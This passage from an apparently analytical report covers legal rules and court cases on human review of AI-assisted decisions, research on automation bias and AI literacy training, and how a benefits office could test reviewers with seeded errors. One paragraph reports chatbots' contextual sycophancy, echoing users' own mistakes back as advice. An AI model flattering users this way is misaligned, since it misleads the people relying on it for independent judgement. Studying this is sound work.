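The California Privacy Protection Agency has adopted rules with a similar test. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Businesses that use it this way must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules come from a consumer privacy law that applies to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office but could cover a large private employer.

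A business counts as having human involvement only if its reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Otherwise, the business must follow the rules on automated decisions, including those on notices and consumers' rights.

| What matters | EU guidelines | UK draft guidance | California rules |
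|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the decision | Authority to change it | Discretion and authority to alter it | Authority to make or change it |
| Understanding | Competence to change the decision | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret and use the output |
| Information considered | All relevant data | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information |
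| Place of training | Possible evidence of competence | A criterion in its own right | Possible evidence of knowledge |

In California, then, a reviewer who learned to interpret the output on the job counts the same as one who took a course. The analysis condition would probably be the hardest for businesses to meet. For example, a recruiter who understands the scores and has the authority to overrule them, but never opens an application, meets only two of the three conditions.

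### An Austrian court on trained advisers

The most detailed recent court decision on these questions comes from Austria. The Public Employment Service had developed AMAS, which estimated jobseekers' job prospects from characteristics such as age, gender, education and health. It placed them in a high, medium or low group, which affected the support they could get. The data protection authority banned it in August 2020 because it saw no sufficient legal basis. The service won its first appeal that December, but in 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision and called for a fresh review, as Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports.

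On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of the employment service, finding that the advisers took the decisions and that Article 22 therefore did not prohibit the system. Training was an important part of the reasoning, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Advisers learned to assess a person's prospects independently and to consider things the system left out, such as motivation, housing problems and debts. The information the system did record was limited, with education on a scale of only three points.

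The court could also rely on safeguards other than training. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first. They were allowed to correct the system's value, and in some cases had to, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a specialist in the regional office to check it for plausibility. They had to document any disagreement with a jobseeker about the assessment. The employment service monitored how often advisers changed the results, so that it could intervene if they routinely accepted them.

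The data protection authority had submitted expert reports saying that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without using their own judgement. The court was not persuaded, and saw "no indications" that advisers would treat the system as decisive despite clear guidelines and the controls. This is the weakest part of the decision as evidence about training, because the reasons PPC Land reports concern how the service had organised the work, not how often advisers corrected wrong classifications. Research on automation bias gives grounds to expect some undue reliance even among well-instructed staff, so a lack of indications is reassuring only if someone has checked for such reliance.

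The court had a practical reason to look mainly at the arrangements, because the service had only run a voluntary pilot and the ban stopped it from making the system mandatory in January 2021. According to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, the service had to delete the data and the project has ended permanently. The judgment is still useful to other deployers because it shows a court giving weight to system-specific training combined with monitoring. It would be less help to an organisation that offered only a general course and did not know how its reviewers behaved. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although Eurofound notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary one.

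### A breach of the AI Act and a claim for damages

So far, the issue has been whether an organisation followed the rules on automated decisions. A claimant who lost three months' income because of a wrong refusal will also want to know who must compensate them.

Because the AI Act creates no right to compensation, this claimant would have to sue under national law. The European Commission calls this private enforcement, as opposed to public enforcement by the authorities. An authority can act against an organisation that took no literacy measures even if nobody was hurt. Conversely, a claimant might win damages from an organisation that had satisfied Article 4 with a suitable course but had given its caseworkers too little time to apply it.

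In a negligence claim, the claimant generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Training is relevant to both. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can breach a duty of care. The reasoning is that a careful organisation would not let staff make decisions about other people using a system they don't understand. A court could treat Article 4, or a warning in the provider's instructions, as a sign of what a careful organisation would have done.

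If the benefits office never told its caseworkers that the system misjudges irregular earnings, a seasonal worker would have a good argument that the office was careless. It could be harder to prove that this carelessness caused the harm. The office might answer that the caseworker already knew about the problem from experience but did not open the file. If so, the missing training made no difference, and the next issue would be whether the caseworker was careless.

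How much a complete training record protects an employer depends on the legal basis of the claim. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer can avoid liability for damage an employee causes if it proves that it selected and supervised the employee with due care, or that the damage would have happened anyway. Training records would help show due care, but the employer would also need evidence of supervision after the training. Contract claims and claims against public bodies follow other rules. English law generally makes an employer liable for an employee's negligence in the course of their work, however well the employer trained them. A complete record might then show that the employer had behaved well without reducing the damages it owes.

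Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR creates a right to compensation, under Article 82. The UK GDPR has an equivalent right, and Shoosmiths add that a breach can also lead to complaints to the ICO, fines and contractual liability. If the benefits office had no legal permission for automated decisions and its caseworkers did no more than confirm refusals, a claimant could argue that the office infringed Article 22 and claim compensation for any resulting damage.

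No reported decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled whether an organisation trained its AI reviewers well enough to avoid liability. The Austrian judgment considered the reviewers' training, but only to decide whether Article 22 applied. The AI Act cannot have produced much case law yet, since enforcement of Article 4 has only just begun and Article 26(2) does not apply. Rulings on other kinds of workplace training and instructions are therefore the best available guide.

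### Stale training in *Allay v Gehlen*

The closest British case is about racial harassment. Allay (UK) Ltd dismissed Mr Gehlen for poor performance after less than a year. He then complained that a colleague had harassed him, and the company's investigation found that the colleague had made racist comments. According to Employment Cases Update's *Allay (UK) Ltd v Gehlen UKEAT/0031/20/AT* (2021), the colleague then had to take further equality and diversity training.

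British equality law makes an employer liable for harassment by its employees, but section 109(4) of the Equality Act 2010 gives the employer a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent it. Allay pointed to equality and diversity training that the colleague and his managers had attended in January 2015, and to a session on bullying and harassment they had attended a month later, according to DLA Piper's *Stale equality training will not provide employers with a defence*. The sessions took place about 20 months before the harassment.

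The employment tribunal rejected the defence because the training was "clearly stale". It inferred this because the colleague had made the remarks and two managers who knew about them had failed to respond as the company's procedures required. Allay hadn't provided refresher training, which would have been a reasonable further step.

On appeal, Allay argued that the law only required it to take reasonable steps and that their effectiveness was irrelevant, according to Harper Macleod's *Can a failure to provide regular and effective equality training*. An organisation might make a very similar argument with a training log under Article 4. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected Allay's argument in *Allay (UK) Ltd v Mr S Gehlen* on 4 February 2021. A tribunal may consider how effective the steps were likely to be when the employer took them and, where appropriate, how effective they later proved.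 It can then ask whether any further step would have been reasonable.

SHRM reports that the appeal judges also found the original course not very impressive, even for a relatively small employer, and criticised the first tribunal for not examining it in more detail. There was evidence that employees had forgotten what they had learned (Lennons Solicitors, *Ongoing discrimination and harassment training key to the reasonable steps defence*). In *A statutory defence for discrimination* (2021), the barrister Joseph England concludes that training should be thorough, refreshed when necessary and more than a box-ticking exercise. But he also notes that a tribunal can consider the time, effort and expense of a step when deciding whether it was reasonable.

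The ruling would apply almost directly if a recruiter discriminated against an applicant while reviewing an AI tool's recommendations and the applicant sued the employer under the Equality Act. The employer could try the same defence, but it would have to show more than a list of people who took a course. The defence would not help if the employer's own selection criteria were discriminatory, because the employer would be answering for its own conduct.

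Outside discrimination law, the ruling is only an analogy. "All reasonable steps" is a much stricter standard than Article 4's duty to take measures, and the employer has to prove it met that standard. Harassment is also easier to recognise than a badly reviewed output. Everyone at Allay should have known the remarks were unacceptable, but a caseworker can read a file carefully and still reach the wrong answer. One missed error would therefore be poor evidence that the caseworker's training had gone stale.

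Even so, the tribunal's reasoning suits AI review quite well. Training on a system can go out of date as soon as the software changes, which may happen in far less than 20 months. Supervisors who see caseworkers accepting obvious errors and do nothing would be in much the same position as Allay's managers. If the benefits office then repeated the same course, its attendance records might even count against it.

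### Blaming the employee in C-741/21

An organisation might accept that its reviewer failed but argue that the reviewer was to blame for ignoring its clear instructions. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument on 11 April 2024 in case C-741/21, *GP v juris GmbH*.

The claimant was a lawyer and a customer of juris, a German company that runs a legal database. He objected in writing to the use of his data for direct marketing, but juris kept sending him advertising letters, and he claimed compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. The company replied that it had a system for handling objections, and it blamed the delay in acting on his partly on an employee who had not followed instructions.

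Under Article 82(3), a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) escapes liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The Court held that a controller can't meet this condition just by showing that someone acting under its authority failed. Such people may process data only on the controller's instructions, and the controller must make sure that they apply those instructions correctly. If a controller could escape liability by blaming an employee, the right to compensation would lose much of its practical value.

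A slide telling caseworkers to read every file would therefore give the benefits office little defence to a GDPR claim. The slide proves that the instruction existed, but the caseworkers didn't follow it. The office would be in a better position if it had checked their work and corrected them.

But the judgment does not make controllers liable for every mistake. The Court held in the same case that a claimant seeking compensation must prove damage and a causal link as well as an infringement of the GDPR. A wrong refusal is also not automatically a data protection infringement. If a caseworker studied the file properly but misunderstood the eligibility rules, the claimant would normally have to appeal under benefits law. The judgment is most relevant where the office claims to have human review but its reviewers only rubber-stamp decisions, because the reviewers' failure may then itself put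 the office in breach of Article 22.

The ruling also covers only Article 82. A national court hearing an ordinary negligence claim would apply its own rules on employers' liability. EU judgments given after Brexit do not bind UK courts, although those courts may consider them.

### Why a court might still accept the record

Research by the American sociologist Lauren Edelman suggests that courts often don't see through a training record, despite *Allay* and *juris*. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, analysed US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to treat the presence of structures such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures as a sign that the employer had complied with the law, without examining whether they worked.

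Edelman argues that vague laws leave organisations to work out what compliance looks like. Organisations create policies, training programmes and complaints offices, which spread because other organisations and their advisers regard them as good practice. Eventually judges come to see these structures, which she calls symbolic, as normal evidence of fairness. Some change how people behave, but a court can't tell which ones if it looks only at whether they exist.

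The study covers another country and another area of law, and its latest opinions are from 1999, so it can't be used to predict how often a European court would accept an AI training log. Judges in the study deferred more when the people suing had little power, and when the case turned on features of an organisation that a judge could not observe directly. Both conditions would often apply to AI review. A person appealing against the loss of a benefit may have no lawyer, and automation bias leaves no visible trace in a single file.

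The Austrian court showed some of the same tendency, inferring that staff exercised independent judgment largely from how the employment service had organised its work. However, those arrangements included a way of noticing when staff routinely accepted the system's output, and a court that wanted to go further could ask for the results of that monitoring. In a case against the benefits office, the office could produce such figures much more easily than the claimant, so a judge who doesn't ask for them may see only the training certificates.

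## Whether training improves the review of AI outputs

Long before the AI Act, psychologists tested whether teaching people about the failures of cockpit automation helped them catch more of those failures. The results gave little reason to think that a warning about automation bias is enough. Experiments with current AI systems have had mixed results, and few of them compare trained people with untrained ones.

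### Pilots and plant operators

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. They distinguish two kinds of error. A pilot makes an error of omission by missing a problem the automation failed to report, and an error of commission by following a wrong instruction from it. A caseworker who accepts an AI system's wrong refusal makes an error of commission.

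In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught students about automation bias before a simulated task. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), the same group tested whether a second crew member, explicit training on the bias, or on-screen prompts to verify the automation would help professional pilots. The bias persisted in crews, and neither the training nor the prompts had a measurable effect. Because the simulator measured actual performance, this result is discouraging for rules that rely on awareness of the bias.

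In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants had only heard that the aid could fail, while others had also seen it fail during training. Those who had seen it fail checked more of the plant's data before accepting a diagnosis, though still less than they needed to.

The clear improvement was in how much people checked. The researchers did not claim that the experience would stop people from following wrong advice, and 24 participants are too few to show whether a rare mistake became rarer. Still, the result suggests that the benefits office would do better to show its caseworkers wrong recommendations during the course than to add a slide about automation bias.

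### Physicians who had all taken a course

Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from three randomised trials by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist in Lahore, and his colleagues. All the physicians had already received AI training. The researchers then randomly varied a factor other than training, and blinded or expert graders scored the physicians' diagnoses of written cases.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested the effect of access to a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested the effect of wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested the effect of cues about how accurate the advice was. The table gives each effect with its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably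 compatible with the data.

| What one group had and the other did not | Physicians | Effect on diagnostic score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a chatbot | 58 | +27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Deliberate errors in the chatbot's advice on three of six cases | 44 | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy cues next to advice that was wrong in three of six cases | 72 | +7.6 (1.4 to 13.9) |

The trial with deliberate errors is the most relevant to reviewers. Its participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for the six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9%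 for the other group. The adjusted loss was 14 points over six cases, which would mean about 28 points per flawed case if all the damage was in the three flawed cases. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), predates the trial, which makes it less likely that the researchers chose their measure to suit the result.

The trial measured performance, and it shows that automation bias can persist after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every physician in the trial had taken it. These physicians lost 14 points. Untrained physicians might have lost the same amount, or they might have lost, say, 25 points, in which case the course prevented almost half of the damage.

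The 14-point difference may also include more than automation bias. The comparison group received correct advice on all six cases. The other group received misleading advice on three of them, so it also missed out on useful advice for those cases. A third group with no advice would have shown how much of the loss came from the misleading advice and how much from the lack of useful advice.

Secondary accounts can easily misreport these results. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a talk announcement, describes the 14-point loss as relative to "unassisted physicians", although both groups were offered advice. It also attributes the 27.5-point gain to "a structured AI literacy intervention", but both groups in that trial had the training and only one had the chatbot. The gain is therefore evidence for giving trained physicians a good chatbot, and a training provider would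 be wrong to quote it as the effect of a course.

In the same trial, however, the chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5). Even after training, then, the physicians did not make full use of advice that was often better than their own judgment. A course that only made them more suspicious of its advice could have widened that gap.

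Physicians who saw accuracy cues scored 7.6 points higher than equally trained colleagues who saw only the recommendation. The cues were a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. The trial tested both cues together, so their separate effects are unknown. The traffic light also gave physicians new information, in effect a second opinion, as well as a reminder to be careful. Changes to the screen can improve reviews by staff who have already been trained.

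### Professional experience

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) introduces a study of human oversight in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from.

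The professionals' oversight did not prevent discrimination by the biased system. With the fair system, decisions showed less gender bias but still favoured some nationalities. The experiment compared AI systems rather than training courses, so it shows how professionals perform but not how much training would improve their performance.

The study suggests two limits to what training could do. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. Teaching them to recognise discrimination would not by itself change that. Discrimination can also be hard to see in a single file. A recruiter who receives one recommendation to reject a woman may have no way of knowing that the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

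Long experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong advice, but not nearly enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A benefits office that relies on its longest-serving caseworkers to catch an AI system's errors should expect them to do better than newcomers but still miss many.

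*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the United States military academy, with the general public. Cadets followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. But they were no more likely than the public to follow correct advice, which shows that resisting bad advice and accepting good advice are separate skills. The comparison can't show that training caused the lower rate, because cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

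### Trained and untrained people compared

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly divided 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school into a trained and an untrained group. The 19 pupils in the trained group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and risks, and how to use it well. The other 17 read only the text's general introduction. All the pupils then solved eight mathematics puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT that they could accept or reject. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

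| | Trained pupils | Untrained pupils | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7.2 (about −27 to +13) |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 36.8% | 19.1% | +17.7 (about +2 to +33) |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the means and standard deviations that Puppart and Aru report. The first interval is so wide that the text could have prevented many errors or caused some. The second is also wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the trained pupils probably rejected more good advice. Across both kinds of recommendation, trained pupils correctly accepted or rejected the advice 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for untrained pupils. The text seems to have made pupils more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

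The consequences depend on how often the system is wrong. If caseworkers in the benefits office behaved like these pupils, an untrained one would catch about 2.2 of the five wrong recommendations each week and set aside about nine of the 45 sound ones. A trained one would catch about 2.6 and set aside about 17. This probably exaggerates the harm, because pupils who rejected ChatGPT's answer could not choose it afterwards, whereas a caseworker who sets aside a sound recommendation can study the file and reach the same decision. That would take the office extra time but would not harm the claimant.

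Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the training text. That is reasonable in a study of how the text affects people who read it. But employees who click through a course that quickly still review files, so the average effect in a workplace could be smaller.

Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a brief warning that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. In another, by Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. The earlier experiments used simulated systems, and people may trust ChatGPT differently. A warning may also help more when it identifies the cases in which the system fails, because readers then know which cases to check.

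General calls for scepticism seem less promising. Peters and Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and deliberately lowered its quality during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an account from the researchers' own project. Explanations are no sure remedy either. The researchers behind The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. (They do accept that oversight can work, and mention child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.)

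The most encouraging result comes from a longer course with practice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, and 40 did not. In the workshop, pupils discussed common faults in the models' answers, then worked in small groups on predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, checking the result and revising the prompt. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts lacked important information, which made a poor answer likely.

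The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the untrained pupils. After accepting a poor prompt, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time and untrained pupils 27.9%. The trained pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher. Unlike the Estonian pupils, they did not become much more suspicious of good material. They accepted 74.4% of the good prompts and the untrained pupils 79.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

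This is evidence of performance on a realistic task, but the comparison is weaker than in the Estonian experiment. Timetables determined which classes took the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. The main analysis also excludes 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker or less motivated than their classmates, their absence would make the workshop look more effective. The benefit appeared mainly on poor prompts, but the difference in benefit between good and poor prompts was not statistically significant.

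Training can also change what people report about themselves without changing their work. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) evaluates an exercise in which people play the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards, the 141 people who did it rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in the comparison group. That difference is about 0.58 standard deviations, close to the average effect on learning that Arthur and colleagues found for workplace training, but self-ratings are weak evidence of learning. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, probably because the materials for both discussed AI's limitations. Without a comparison group, the researchers could easily have attributed that fall to the exercise.

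*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) examines chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, which few courses cover. Participants ranked items for survival scenarios, consulted an assistant and then gave a final ranking. Literacy training had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings. For every four additional wrong items in a participant's initial ranking, the assistant's advice contained about one more. A caseworker who tells a chatbot what they think before asking for advice may therefore get their own mistake back and take it for independent confirmation.

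A good result can mislead if the AI in the test is nearly always right. The study plan *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* calls earlier findings on AI literacy mixed and gives an example. In an experiment by Pinski and colleagues (2023), people who read about AI delegated 14.1 percentage points more of their tasks to it. This looked like a success because the AI generally improved performance. The same readiness to delegate could do harm with a system that is often wrong, and a test in which the AI mostly gives good advice would not reveal this.

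### Whether a literacy score identifies a good reviewer

Many organisations will want to use a questionnaire because it is much cheaper than a realistic test. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales, of which 13 rely on self-ratings and only three test what people can do. Few had evidence of "responsiveness", the ability to register a change in the person. This is a serious gap for employers, who need that ability in a scale to tell whether a course worked. Interface, citing the same review, adds that nobody had tested any of the scales across cultures, which matters to a company comparing staff in Germany and Portugal.

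Later work supports testing people's knowledge over asking them to rate it themselves. Jin and colleagues (2024) developed *GLAT*, a multiple-choice test with 20 questions, and found that its scores were better than self-ratings at predicting how well students did on tasks with generative AI. Doing well with a chatbot is not the same as catching its errors, so a good score would be proof of learning but only indirect evidence of how well someone reviews AI outputs.

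The pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study filled in one questionnaire on their attitudes to generative AI and another on how well they monitor their own thinking. Neither score reliably predicted how they handled the chatbot or how well they solved the problems. The AI questionnaire had not been formally validated for their age group, so a better one might predict more. Self-ratings also failed to match behaviour among the Estonian pupils. Those who had read the training text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they were no better at choosing which recommendations to accept. They did not feel significantly better informed than the others about ChatGPT's limitations, the most relevant subject for a reviewer.

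People with higher AI literacy may even be worse at judging their own performance. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* summarises a study by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, cited in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. People using ChatGPT overestimated their performance whatever their skill, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated it more. This is a correlation, so it does not show that a course makes anyone overconfident. But it is a good reason not to ask caseworkers how well they review the system's recommendations, and especially not to rely on the answers of those who know most about AI.

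### Interface's claim that no evidence exists

Interface's policy brief of 25 August 2026 exists in two versions. In the downloadable version, Interface states that "no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme" does what Article 4 calls for, and makes the same point in the executive summary. In the revised web version, Interface replaces this statement by naming alignment, quality and measurement as areas that "require particular attention", and says that validated assessments would let organisations find out whether their measures improve understanding.

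Interface does not explain the change, but the downloadable version describes the original Article 4 and treats the amendment as a provisional agreement, while the web version describes the current text. The statement was easy to defend under the original duty because no validated test could have shown that staff had reached "a sufficient level". Under the current text, a programme can support the development of literacy by even slightly improving what people know or can do, and there is published evidence that the French workshop did this.

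The original statement is therefore too sweeping for the current Article 4, but close to the truth for workplaces. The French and Estonian experiments tested pupils, and the physician study had no untrained comparison group. None of these studies took employees who review a particular AI system, trained some of them on it and compared how many real errors each group then caught. In the downloadable version, Interface plausibly attributes this gap to companies mostly training people to use AI productively and to course sellers having little incentive to test whether anyone has learned anything.

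The lack of evidence also doesn't show that workplace training fails. A two-hour course built around the benefits system's known weaknesses might work better than anything in these experiments, because it could teach caseworkers exactly where to look. No published study has yet tested such a course.

### Reviewing files months after a course

In the experiments with pupils, the longest known gap between training and test is two days, and the Estonian pupils started their puzzles within minutes of finishing the text. A caseworker may take a course in January and review a difficult file in September, but neither experiment measured how much of the training's effect would last that long. The broader research on workplace training doesn't settle this either, because researchers measured learning less than a month after the course on average.

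Errors are also much rarer in the benefits office, where one in ten recommendations is wrong. In the Estonian experiment half were wrong, as were three of the six in the physician trials that included errors. Participants who see an error in every second case soon have reason to look for more, while a caseworker may read 20 sound recommendations in a row. Results from experiments with many errors could therefore overstate how many a reviewer would catch in ordinary work.

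The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Training does not remove the extra work of correcting a recommendation in an office, where reviewers may have to write a justification while other claimants wait. Study participants usually have only a few cases and no queue.

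The office's caseworkers have some advantages over the pupils. They know benefits law and see the same system every day, whereas the pupils faced unfamiliar puzzles. Caseworkers can also ask a colleague or phone the claimant. An experienced caseworker who learns that the system misjudges irregular earnings has a specific fault to check for, and may remember it for longer than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

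Caseworkers' experience after the course may matter as much as the course itself. Six months later, a caseworker has reviewed about 1,300 recommendations, of which about 1,170 were right. Dratsch and colleagues needed only ten correct suggestions to establish their system's credibility with radiologists before showing them wrong ones. Unless caseworkers find out which recommendations were wrong, they will mostly see reasons to trust the system in their daily work, which could gradually undo any caution they learned in January.

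## How an organisation could show that training works

The benefits office can plant wrong recommendations and count how many its caseworkers catch. It could then show the caseworkers the errors they missed, feedback they don't get in their daily work. The UK Information Commissioner's Office already suggests test cases of this kind, but an organisation can learn about its training from the results only if it designs the test carefully.

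### Running a seeded-error test

All 40 caseworkers have taken the two-hour online course. Suppose the office now develops a half-day course in which they practise on wrong recommendations, and wants to know whether it helps.

To show that training works, a benefits office first needs test cases with known answers. The best source is the system's past mistakes, which the office can find in successful appeals and in files that supervisors have rechecked. Appeals alone would miss most wrongly granted benefits. Two experienced colleagues who are not taking part in the test should each work out the right decision without seeing the system's recommendation, and the office should drop any case on which they disagree. It also needs cases in which the system was right, including some that look odd at first sight.

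The office then turns these cases into fictitious applications and adds them to the ordinary queues. Caseworkers should know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are tests. If each caseworker gets two test files with wrong recommendations and two with correct ones a week, on top of the usual 50 files, the share of wrong recommendations rises from 10% to 13%. That is much closer to normal work than the training experiments in which half the outputs were wrong.

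The office randomly picks 20 of the 40 caseworkers to take the new course first, because people who volunteer for extra training may already be the most careful. It tests all 40 before and after the course and records the recommendation, the right answer and the caseworker's decision on each seeded file. It then calculates the share of wrong outputs caught and the share of right outputs wrongly overturned. It should also check whether the final decision is correct, since a caseworker can reject a wrong refusal and then award the wrong amount.

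The effect of the course is the change in the trained group minus the change in the other group. If the trained caseworkers go from catching 60% of seeded errors to 75%, and the others go from 60% to 65%, the best estimate of the effect is ten percentage points. The other five points of the trained group's gain probably come from practice.

About six months later, the office repeats the test with fresh cases. The second group should not take the course until after this test, so that the office still has an untrained group to compare with the first. The office should also withhold individual feedback until the last round is over, because caseworkers who learn that a file was a test may treat later files differently.

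Once Article 26(2) of the AI Act applies, everyone who oversees the system must have the necessary training, so the office can't leave half its reviewers untrained. It can still compare a new course with the existing one.

### Catching more errors without judging better

Suppose reviewers in another organisation catch 60% of wrong outputs before a course and wrongly overturn 5% of right ones. Afterwards they catch 75% and wrongly overturn 12%, while a comparison group's rates do not change. A manager who looked only at the errors caught would call the course a success and miss the increase in right outputs overturned.

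Psychologists have a standard way of checking this, called signal detection theory. It assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. A course can help people tell the two kinds apart, or it can simply lower the threshold so that they object more often to everything. The measure of how well they tell them apart is sensitivity, written d':

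d' = z(share of wrong outputs caught) − z(share of right outputs wrongly overturned)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1. A reviewer who objects equally often to right and wrong outputs has a d' of 0.

Before the course, d' is 0.253 − (−1.645), or 1.90. After it, d' is 0.674 − (−1.175), or 1.85. The reviewers became more willing to object but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The table applies these results to 1,000 cases, 50 of them with wrong outputs, and adds a course that did improve judgement.

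| | Before the course | After the course | After a better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Right outputs overturned | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.90 | 1.85 | 2.32 |
| Wrong outputs missed, out of 50 | 20 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Right outputs overturned, out of 950 | 47.5 | 114 | 47.5 |
| Final errors | about 68 | about 127 | 60 |

Final errors nearly double after the first course, because right outputs are much more common than wrong ones. Accepting every output would have led to 50 errors, fewer than in any of the three columns. In the benefits office, where one recommendation in ten is wrong, accepting every output would lead to 100 errors in 1,000. Review by the same people would result in 85 errors before the course and 133 after it.

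These totals are accurate only if every overturned right output becomes a wrong decision. If an objection only sends the file to a supervisor who sorts it out, the main loss is time. The totals also give all errors equal weight, which an organisation may not want. After the first course, reviewers catch 7.5 more wrong outputs and overturn 66.5 more right ones, or about nine for each extra wrong output caught. An office that considers a missed error more than nine times as harmful as a wrongly overturned output could reasonably prefer how the reviewers performed after the course. It should decide how to weight the two kinds of error before it sees the results.

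One weakness of sensitivity (d') is that it assumes suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs. Another is that it has no finite value if a reviewer catches every seeded error, which happens easily in a short test. A common correction adds half a case to each count and one case to each total. Because of these weaknesses, an organisation should report both rates alongside d'.

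### How many seeded errors a test needs

Chance has a large effect on small tests. Suppose a caseworker catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, or 80%. The Wilson interval, a standard way of calculating the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result, is

(p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)) / (1 + k²/n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number of seeded errors and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from roughly 58% to 92%. The office can't tell whether this caseworker would catch six errors in ten over the long run or nine in ten.

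A test of this size can still identify very weak reviewers. If a caseworker catches two of 20 errors, the confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 3% to 30%, and even a 30% rate is a good reason to take them off the task.

Measuring the effect of a course takes far more data. The approximate number of seeded errors needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

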